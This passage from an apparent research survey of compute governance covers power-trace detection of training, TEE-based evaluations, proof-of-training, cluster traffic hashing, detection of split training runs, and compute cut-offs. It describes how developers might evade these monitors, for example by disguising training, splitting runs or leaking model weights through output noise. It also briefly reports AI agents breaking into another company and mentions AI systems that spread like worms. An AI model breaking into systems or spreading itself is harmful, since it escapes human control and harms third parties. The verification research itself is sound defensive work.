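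But errors on accelerators in the same building are unlikely to be independent. The accelerators often run the same model, receive software updates together and warm up on the same afternoons. On the same chip, Kimpson's software flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. If whatever caused the difference affected a whole hall, thousands of alarms could go off together.

A single power meter for the whole site measures the combined power draw of all the chips. If 10,000 chips train in step, their pulses add up to 10,000 times the pulse of one chip. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of chips, to about 100 times the fluctuations of one chip. The ratio of the pulse to these fluctuations would then be about 100 times higher than on one chip.

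Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated power data. Their detector looks for a regular pulse and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, as happens in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. A simpler test without this tracking found 98% of runs with a fixed rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted substantially. The new detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

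A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at each site. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive windows and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely to be due to chance. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, or about one every two years at a site. By comparison, 10,000 separate monitors would produce 27,000 a day at Kimpson's observed rate.

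The comparison favours the site meter too much, because its data came from a computer model. The training half of the model is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They also warn that false alarms at a real site might cluster over weeks, so each site would need its own calibration.

Ordinary equipment can also produce a training-like pulse. Kimpson and colleagues found one caused by an Nvidia A100's power management, and think a group of servers used only to read prompts might produce another. A verifier could keep a list of known pulses at each site, but compiling the list would require access to the hardware.

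Many data centres will be allowed to do some training, such as fine-tuning, and the meter alone does not show which job a pulse comes from or how large that job is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much computing a power trace could conceal, which is a separate question. The detector can also detect only training in which the chips work in step, at a rhythm within the range it searches.

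None of these studies measured a cluster of thousands of accelerators. The largest machine in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment had eight GPUs, and Kimpson did not try one probe on several GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was easier to detect than training on one, which is encouraging. Compute providers are best placed to test larger clusters because they have the clusters and meters, and could ask customers about their workloads.

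### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods treat a job as either training or inference. Reinforcement learning involves both, since the model generates its own attempts and then learns from them. Heim and colleagues put it in the enhancement stage, which they describe as smaller than the main training. Their favourable rating for workload classification covers only large-scale pre-training and inference.

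The split between training and inference depends on how much of the generated text the developer trains on. By the usual count, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, three quarters of the operations are training. If the model generates ten attempts and the developer trains only on the best one, each token of that attempt takes about 20 operations per parameter for generation and six for training, so 77% of the operations are inference. Inference would take an even larger share of the time, because generation tends to use a chip's computing power less fully.

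Energy use per token is one of the main clues that a workload is training, but it is a weaker clue for runs that spend most of their operations generating attempts. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training will always be hard to hide because it takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, but the average for such a run would be much closer to that of inference.

In reinforcement learning, developers can also generate attempts on one group of machines and update the weights on another. The first group would look like an ordinary inference service, except that it has no public users. Network records might connect the two groups, because the updating machines have to keep sending new weights to the generating ones. None of the three experiments on real chips measured traffic between separate machines, and none listed reinforcement learning among the ordinary training it recorded.

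A provider that classified each accelerator separately could record most of a reinforcement-learning run as inference, even though EU guidance seems to count the compute used to generate attempts towards the model's training compute. To classify that compute correctly, the provider would have to know that the machines generating attempts and the machines updating the model belonged to one project. At present, it would probably have to learn this from the customer's declaration.

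## Proving details of a workload without revealing code or data

Bills, power readings and network counts show how much computing a customer used and roughly what kind. They can't show which data went into a model, because training on a page of chemistry takes about as much power as training on a page of poetry. They also can't show which model is answering users' questions, whether its developer ran a required safety test, or whether the training run described to a regulator is the one that took place.

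A provider could settle these questions by reading the customer's files, which it promises not to do. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. But *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, says such proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Researchers have therefore worked on methods that need less computation, but each requires the two sides to trust something.

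| Method | What the developer supplies | What the checker learns | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested execution | The model, and its consent to a test program | The result of that program, signed by the chip | The chip maker, the program and the building's physical security |
| Saved snapshots with partial recomputation | Training data, code, settings and snapshots of the weights | Whether the declared data produced the weights, apart from small additions | The place where the checker handles the data |
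| Traffic commitments | The original of any message the checker picks | Whether the declared work explains what entered and left the cluster | That no hidden connection exists, and the site that repeats the work |

### Tests inside a protected area

A trusted execution environment (TEE), which can keep weights secret from a data centre's staff, can also run a test and sign the result. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret one, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The trial went as follows:

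1. Each side put its real material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and attached rules about who could see the results.
3. Both sides read and signed the program, and could check the attestation of the rented machine, an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.
4. The two servers sent the real model and questions, encrypted, into the protected area.
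5. The program ran and sent the results only to the researcher. The machine then shut down and deleted what remained.

This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call and no secrets were involved. The researcher could also see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide.

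OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot on a commercial model. The evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts on Google Cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. Hiding the prompts makes the test harder to cheat, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. However, OpenMined made the software, so this is not an independent account. The evaluators also had to trust Google not to tamper with the hardware, because Google owned the machines and commercial TEEs do not stop an attacker with physical access.

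Governments have begun to take an interest in these methods. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to work with OpenMined on tests in which models, data or questions stay secret, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. In *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks cloud providers and specialists in confidential computing and verification for information.

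A test result is of little use if the developer then releases a different model. A regulator could check that the tested and released models match by comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing even one bit of a file produces a different hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside TEEs so that users as well as auditors can check the results. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an existing Microsoft service that runs a language model in a TEE and publishes which versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions are approved. If the signed test result and the public service both gave the same hash of the weights, the regulator would know that users were getting the tested model. Any later adjustment to the weights would change the hash, so the regulator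 would also need a rule about when to repeat the test.

Attesting a whole training run is harder. Ansari cites an earlier finding that GPU confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. Until it works across whole clusters, Ansari considers TEEs better suited to small checks on one GPU than to frontier training.

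### Snapshots and partial recomputation

A checker can also repeat parts of the training. Researchers first designed this method to let developers prove that they owned a model, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted it for regulation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then worked out and tested a fuller version:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash from the entire dataset. This hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
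2. During training, the software saves snapshots of the weights, as it normally would.
3. Afterwards, the developer gives the checker the data, code, settings and snapshots.
4. The checker recalculates the hash and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data match it.
5. The checker tests whether each snapshot "remembers" the data that supposedly came just before it. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than unfamiliar text, and this advantage gradually fades.
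6. The checker measures how far the weights moved between snapshots. Where the movement looks odd, and in some places chosen at random, it repeats the training from one snapshot to the next. Hardware noise means that the results never match exactly, so the checker has to allow a small difference.

The first step prevents a developer from working backwards from the weights to find an innocent dataset that would have produced them, because changing one item reshuffles the whole dataset.

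Steps 4 and 5 use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the checker samples 1% of the data. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that is 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 50 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Repeating parts of the training takes additional compute.

Choi and colleagues tried the method on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, dividing its training into 18 segments. They then forged records to test the checks. One forgery joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, which would hide whatever the second model had learned before the join. The weights jumped at the join, and the later snapshots had not memorized the earlier data. Another forgery disguised the jump with invented snapshots in between, but these had not memorized the data they had supposedly just been trained on.

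Secret extra data was harder to find. The memory test can't detect it because the checker doesn't know what to test for. Repeating the affected segment of training did expose it, even when the researchers had added only 5% more data to that segment (about 25 million tokens of computer code, or 0.3% of the whole run).

The checker still has to choose the right segment to repeat. If a developer added secret data to half of the 18 segments, repeating five at random would catch at least one altered segment more than 98% of the time. If the developer altered only one segment, the chance would be 28%. Unusual changes in the weights may show which segment to repeat, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments could escape detection. This is a serious gap, because a small collection of documents on weapons might be exactly what a regulator wants to keep out of a model.

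The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training material, so nobody can hash that material in advance. No one has shown that the method works at frontier scale either. By the usual approximation, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the EU threshold. The memory effect became clearer in larger models, though, up to a billion parameters.

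In this version the checker sees everything, including the weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could hand over only hashes at first, then supply the real files later on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, repeating parts of the work at such a site could verify practically every property of a training run. A compute provider would have suitable hardware, but it would be a poor choice of neutral host if it had invested in the developer or competed with it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists building a sufficiently trustworthy cluster as an unsolved problem.

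Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't show that the developer did no others. One remedy is for each chip to occasionally save a signed snapshot of its memory, so that the developer has to account for every snapshot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of this as medium and estimates that it is one to five years away.

### Recording what enters and leaves the cluster

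Another remedy is to record all the traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design, aimed at governments or companies that don't trust each other. It works in these steps:

1. Every cable that connects the cluster to the outside passes through a gateway device.
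2. The device overwrites details in the packets' headers, such as port numbers, that the operator could use to send hidden messages. Each side contributes to the random replacement values, so neither can choose them. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
3. The device calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these to the checker. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
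4. The operator stores the original messages.
5. The checker later picks some hashes. The operator sends the matching inputs and outputs to a secure site, which repeats the computation and calculates the hashes again.

If the hashes match, the cluster did the declared work. The hashes also keep the operator from inventing a different history later. The checker needs to test only a sample of the records. If 0.1% of them were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If every sampled record passes the check and the declared work accounts for most of the cluster's capacity, little capacity is left for secret jobs.

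Nobody has built the device, so its costs are estimates. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte message, which is very wasteful but gives an upper limit on storage. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, requiring €22.5 million of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The checker would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Grouping messages could reduce both amounts of storage by several orders of magnitude. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

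Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while the example cluster would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They point out that other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, so the required speed looks achievable with several devices.

The grouping also helps protect privacy. Nobody can reverse a hash, but a checker can hash likely messages and look for a match. If each hash covered a single token, the checker would need to try only about 200,000 possibilities. Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least ten tokens per message, or one hash for every 100 packets.

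The design assumes that data has no other way out of the building, such as a hidden radio, so someone has to watch the site. Even then, an operator could leak a lot of data through the model's own answers. Chips don't always produce identical outputs, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could use these to encode about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes the outputs exactly repeatable would close most of this leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that this is becoming practical. An operator could also send data by faking hardware failures, but only about a thousand bits a day.

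The gateway is better at showing that nothing secret came out than at showing what happened inside. An operator could train a forbidden model without the gateway detecting it, as long as the results stayed in the building. It could also bring in undeclared training data disguised as users' questions, since the design doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming data.

### Ansari's readiness ratings

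In his April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, including several that need only a provider's existing records.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Providers' usage records; workload classification for cooperative customers; rough power monitoring; analysis of chip trade data; on-site inspection; account cut-offs; export controls; licensing based on reports |
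| Near term: needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks; classification that resists disguise; locating chips by software; chip registries; attestation with commercial TEEs; external limits on cluster networks; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip; attestation of whole workloads; proof of training; guarantee processors; off-switches and remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
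| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties approve it cryptographically; network limits built into chips |

Most mechanisms in the third group need new or modified chips. Proof of training is an exception, since the method developed by Choi and colleagues already runs on ordinary GPUs but is not yet secure enough. The mechanisms that Ansari considers most useful for an international treaty are mainly in the third group, apart from on-site inspection. Governments could insist on new chip features because a few companies control chipmaking, but he warns that this control could weaken between about 2032 and 2036.

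Ansari thinks breakable hardware is good enough if cheating costs companies more than complying and if cheating by governments leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

The ratings are one researcher's judgments, based on published work. He rates workload classification as deployable partly because he takes the 95% accuracy on MIT's data to be accuracy in detecting training. But the labelled jobs in that data were all training, so the figure can't show how well a classifier distinguishes training from other work. The direct experiments of 2026 support his rating better. The 20 mechanisms he rates do not include hashing a cluster's traffic.

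### Confidentiality against monitoring

Confidential computing lets customers prove chosen facts about a workload while hiding everything else. Heim and colleagues regard this secrecy as an advantage for international trust, because a government can't force a provider to hand over data the provider can't read. The secrecy would also protect a customer who was breaking the rules.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers automated checks on what cloud customers do with AI. For customers who run their own models on rented machines, such checks might require advances in confidential computing, and the paper expresses doubt that they would be legally and commercially workable at the necessary scale. *AI Security Priorities* lists monitoring among the practical needs that designers of confidential AI systems must balance against security.

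The provider would still have its billing records, power meters and network switches. But the power readings that help a provider recognise training can also help an attacker work out what a TEE is processing. If chip makers smoothed out the power draw to protect secrets, they might also hide the regular rise and fall in power that indicates training.

A law could allow large customers to hide their work on condition that they attest to certain facts about it. Heim and colleagues note that confidential computing could serve this purpose if regulators required providers to check finer details, but they do not draft a rule. One could work like this:

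1. The law lists the facts that a customer above a compute threshold must prove, such as the type of workload, the hash of the model and the result of a required safety test.
2. An auditor reviews a small program that records these facts, and publishes its hash.
3. The customer runs this program in the TEE of every accelerator it rents, alongside its own secret code.
4. The chips send signed reports at regular intervals. The provider can check the signatures and the program's hash, but learns only the listed facts.
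5. The provider treats a missing or invalid report as a failed check.

The provider would still need its billing records, because an attestation covers only the chips that send one. It would have to compare the number of chips reporting with the number billed, since a customer could hide a training run at the EU threshold on just a tenth of a large cluster.

Such a rule would suit inference better than research. A public service can run the same software for weeks, so an auditor could approve all of it and the report would be easy to interpret. Researchers may change their training code every day, and a small reporting program might not identify what unfamiliar code was doing. Reviewing each version would take too long, since participants in the 2024 trial needed almost 27 minutes to agree on one simple test.

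When the provider and the developer are the same company, the reports would have to go to an outside body. The company would have unlimited physical access to the chips that sign the reports, so a regulator would also need inspectors at the site or a gateway on its cables.

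## Activity that no single provider sees

Inspectors and gateways help only if someone knows which sites to check and which jobs belong together. A provider's records cover only its own machines. A developer can split one training run among several accounts or providers, train in a data centre it owns, or rent from a provider in a country without comparable rules. A run that the law covers could then go unreported even if every provider followed the rules that apply to it.

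### Why providers should watch the rate

Researchers call it "compute structuring" when a developer divides or disguises its work to avoid regulation. The term comes from banking, where "structuring" means splitting up large deposits for the same purpose. In 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed detecting it as an open challenge. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025, and again in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), that providers can probably detect it.

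A developer can split a training run among providers sequentially or in parallel. In a sequential split, one provider's machines train the model for a while and another provider's machines continue from the saved weights. In a parallel split, several providers' machines train at the same time and exchange updates.

Splitting a workload across providers one after another can keep the total computation at each provider below a legal threshold, but it does not reduce the number of accelerators the developer needs at any moment. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of computation, in operations per second, as well as the total.

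Seferis and Fist would set the rate limit low enough that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. By then, other models would have overtaken it and regulators would have had time to react. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the output of some 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the same time takes about 310 H100s.

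Their procedure has five steps:

1. Each provider compares every job with limits on total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines.
2. It labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as such or if it exceeds all three limits, and "potentially training" if it exceeds only one or two.
3. Whoever holds the pooled records gathers each customer's labelled jobs and adds up those that ran one after another.
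4. They also add up jobs that ran at the same time, if the machines exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. Inspectors investigate if a combined total or rate exceeds its limit.

The limit on total operations in step 1 has to be far below the legal threshold, because small jobs can add up to a large one. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26. A customer with 380 H100s would reach that limit in 90 days, so providers would flag a lot of ordinary work. The later steps would clear most of it, but providers would still have to send the records.

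### Three providers with a third each

Suppose a developer trains a model on 39,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The run takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. Three providers each supply a third of the computing.

| | Sequential split | Parallel split |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at each provider | 39,000 H100s for 30 days | 13,000 H100s for 90 days |
| Total at each provider | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
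| Rate at each provider | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 4.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Evidence in the pooled records | Same customer or owner; consecutive dates; transfer of a saved model | Same customer or owner; same dates; repeated traffic between the sites |

Each provider's total is a third of the threshold, so a rule based on totals would miss the run. If the run uses the providers one after another, a rule based on computing speed would catch it, because each provider spends a month supplying a cluster fast enough to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Each provider can report this without the others' data.

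In the parallel split, each provider's rate is a third as high. That is still four times the three-year limit, so each provider would label the job. But from one provider's records alone, the job could be an independent run below the American threshold. The pooled records would show that one customer had three such jobs on the same dates and that the three sites kept exchanging data. The three jobs' totals add up to 1.02 × 10^26.

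This evidence would justify questions but would not prove evasion. Anthropic openly rents from many providers, so a shared database would link its jobs all the time. Investigators would have to compare the combined total with what the developer had reported.

The procedure groups jobs by customer, so it depends on the identity check. If the developer had rented through three front companies, the transfer of a saved model might be the only link between the sequential jobs in the pooled records. Repeated traffic could still link the parallel jobs.

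This defence also depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari warn that it fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Their classifier recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs, but they tested it only on machines with up to eight. Disguising training also reduced a job's performance by 28% to 69% in experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp. Seferis and Fist say that a customer can add fake activity to a training run but cannot reduce the computing the run needs, so their first step relies on simple limits.

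### Sharing records between competitors

A provider can easily combine records from its own data centres. Combining records across companies is harder, because competitors would learn who is buying how much compute. Heim and colleagues warn that such exchanges could raise antitrust problems and call for a technical system that protects customers' privacy.

Seferis and Fist propose letting providers share records with one another or send them to a central regulator, with code numbers in place of customers' names. Each customer would need the same code at every provider. A hash of the company's registration number would meet that requirement, but anyone with a copy of the company register could work out the name. A trusted body would probably have to assign the codes.

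Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could limit the intrusion by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would work for the sequential split, where the rate alone is suspicious. In the parallel split, no provider would have such grounds until someone had pooled the records, so each would have to submit a short record of every job above the limits.

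Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, though they say the precise number is unimportant. Anthropic alone has large contracts with six providers. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, analyses a sample of 19 European companies that specialise in AI computing. Few of them may be large enough to support a whole frontier run, but a smaller company can still supply part of one, and any company outside the pool leaves a gap.

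Heim and colleagues expect the size of frontier runs to deter developers from splitting them among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share of a next-generation run below it. The argument is much weaker for a run slightly above the threshold, which a developer could split between two providers.

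### Training over long distances

Parallel splits used to be impractical because of the amount of data the machines exchange. Accelerators in ordinary training work in step, so a slow connection holds up the whole run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, each site would have to send and receive about 5.4 terabytes per update. Over a typical home connection, each exchange would take eight days and the full run about 5,000 years.

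Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality. Other methods also compress the updates. The loss of quality grows with the number of copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute for the same result.

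*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines and nobody is in overall control.

Companies already train single models across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. The main reason is electricity, since the largest runs need well over 100 megawatts and may need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that a newer version of DiLoCo had trained a model more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation,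 and that the method works at ordinary internet speeds. A provider that coordinates such a run has all the records, but a regulator that examines one building at a time could miss it.

Decentralised runs are much smaller. At the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any known run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run in which participants, in return for rewards, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The paper calls it the largest collaborative run of its kind. By the usual approximation, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold.

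These projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they can gather enough machines to do so this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and at its peak had enough computing power for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

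Decentralised training is much closer to the fixed legal thresholds than to the frontier, which keeps moving. If it kept growing 20-fold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, it would reach the EU threshold around March 2027 and the American threshold by the end of 2027. A decentralised run that large might have no single customer for a provider to identify.

These advances also weaken Seferis and Fist's case, which relied on researchers having trained only small models this way, with up to a billion parameters, and on the remaining traffic being easy to detect. Covenant-72B is 72 times the size of the biggest of those models. As for the traffic, ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3 would require each site to send and receive about 1.3 million terabytes. Cutting that to a thousandth would leave 1,300 terabytes, or an average of 1.3 gigabits a second over 90 days. A data centre that serves the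 public could easily send that much, so the provider would also have to look at where the data went and when.

The timing may not help much, because INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could disguise the pattern. They expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information. The volume of data exchanged may also keep falling. The developers of Covenant-72B compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and *SPICE* (2026) describes another method, which exchanges smaller parts of the model with more partners. If it does keep falling, whoever sets the data limit in Seferis and Fist's fourth step would have to keep lowering it. Seferis and Fist concede that their procedure would fail if the sites needed to exchange almost nothing, and suggest that providers might then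 need signed reports from the chips.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the machines that generate attempts can work with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, a decentralised project with more than 800 contributing machines, generating attempts took four times as much compute as learning from them, so most of the run would have looked like inference.

### Developers that own their data centres

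Google, Meta and SpaceX train models on machines they own, so the records of that training in any shared pool would come from another part of the same company. Heim and colleagues point out that both parts profit from rapid progress in AI, which gives them strong reasons to agree on a false report. They suggest learning from bank regulators, who face a similar problem when a corporation runs its own bank. Possible remedies include rules that keep the data-centre business independent of the AI laboratory, protection for whistleblowers, and direct inspections.

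Inspectors would need a list of sites to visit. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, would have supplied one. It required companies to report the location and computing power of every cluster that exceeded 10^20 operations a second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Ansari sees the order as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if an owner had reason to lie.

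The limit of 10^20 operations a second was also too high to cover every cluster that could complete a reportable training run. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak rate. The 39,000 in the example could complete such a run in 90 days, but they would reach only 3.9 × 10^19 operations a second, so their owner would not have had to register them.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines a much stricter proposal to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. His simulations suggest that even this would not reliably prevent developers from combining small unregistered sites for large training runs, though the simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He recommends that registration also take account of the accelerators' memory, and that regulators track chips, examine company accounts and encourage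 whistleblowers.

An owner might leave a site off the list. Rahman thinks this would not work for a frontier-scale data centre, because its electricity use shows up on the grid and its buildings are visible to satellites. Infrared images can also reveal its heat. Smaller sites are harder to find, so regulators would need a separate record of where the chips went. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips. If the registry showed that a company had bought 150,000 accelerators but its registered sites held 111,000, inspectors would know that 39,000 were unaccounted for.

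Finding all the chips still does not show what they are doing. Inspectors would need the owner's logs, along with sensors or signed chip readings that the owner couldn't alter. They would also have to check the links between a company's sites, since a run could span several of them. (US export rules have their own definition of when data centres count as linked.)

### Common standards and access to chips

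A developer that dislikes one country's rules can rent machines in another without moving its staff. Heim and colleagues warn that if the United States acted alone, customers and providers could move to countries with weaker rules. American companies would then lose business, and the government would no longer see the riskiest projects.

They suggest an international body, modelled on banking's Financial Action Task Force, to align national rules on compute and help countries share information. Such a body would have to check what its members actually did. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that the task force and the UN's aviation and shipping agencies monitor whether countries adopt good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them.

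Countries follow banking standards partly because they may otherwise lose easy access to the American banking system. The United States and its allies could use access to advanced chips in the same way, because they control the manufacture of the most advanced ones. They could allow sales only to countries that make their compute providers identify large customers, keep records and share data.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty of this kind, a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A separate International AI Agency would monitor members' domestic rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an international council decide which chips need approval and how many each class of buyer may have, and that national governments enforce its decisions. *The Open-Weight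 Paradox* (2026) argues that the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule showed that the US government was willing to make market access depend on verifiable compliance.

Such a club could withhold new chips but would have much less power over the chips a country already had. Its influence would depend on members needing regular upgrades.

### Objections to a chip club

The scheme would reduce its founders' sales, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could seriously hurt the American semiconductor industry and weaken the country's technological lead. Providers in member countries could also lose customers who feared that governments would misuse the records. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Even close allies have trouble sharing data, and the European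 Court of Justice has struck down two transatlantic agreements on personal data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would then pass on some of the information.

Governments also have less reason to cooperate on this than on money laundering. Nearly all of them want to stop organised crime, but some doubt that AI is especially dangerous. Heim and colleagues expect that some governments may keep their rules weak to attract investment, much as Ireland kept corporate taxes low.

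National compute programmes could make countries less willing to accept common rules. India, Japan and the United Kingdom have explored building more of their own capacity, and the EU plans large public-private data centres called AI gigafactories. The think tank interface doubts that many of the gigafactories will train frontier models, because Europe has only one leading AI developer, Mistral. A programme that imports its accelerators would still depend on the club for new ones.

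Chinese chips could eventually end that dependence. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the computing capacity of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. That gap matters much less for exceeding a legal threshold than for competing at the frontier. The largest data centres of late 2025 had the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Even if Colossus 2 were no larger than that, the Horinger data centre would have the capacity of about 21,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in about five and a half months at 34% utilisation.

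China's participation would therefore matter a great deal. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and by March 2024 they had also agreed to work together on reducing AI risks. But neither step created common rules for compute providers. In April 2026, Ansari still described international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation.

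## Cutting off access to compute

A compute provider can stop serving a customer under its contract or national law, but no international body can order it to. Microsoft cut off two customers in 2025. In 2026, two AI developers switched off their own models, one because of a government order and the other after its AI agents broke into another company.

### From a question to a closed account

A provider can respond to a suspected violation in steps of increasing severity:

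1. It asks the customer to explain a mismatch, such as a training-like power pattern on machines declared for inference.
2. It refuses to supply new capacity until it has an answer. Existing work continues.
3. It slows or pauses a job by taking machines away, limiting their power or restricting the network links between them.
4. It suspends the account. Nothing runs, but the provider keeps the customer's files.
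5. It ends the contract and eventually deletes the files.
6. It reports the customer to the authorities, which it may also do earlier.

Heim and colleagues note that laws already require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Providers have no similar duty for dangerous AI training, since the US rule that would have required them to report some foreign customers' training runs never took effect.

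The early steps cost an innocent customer little. A pause is much more expensive, because a customer with 38,000 H100s would lose about $0.9 million a day even at $1 per chip-hour. Restricting the network may be a cheaper way to stop hidden training on machines rented for inference, because cutting the links between groups of machines would cripple a large training run but barely disrupt a legitimate public service.

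### Accounts and models

A provider can suspend an account using only its billing records, which already show which machines and files belong to the account. To stop one model, it must also know which of those machines are running the model, which requires looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues give examples of both, such as refusing access to a customer that lacks a required licence and disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

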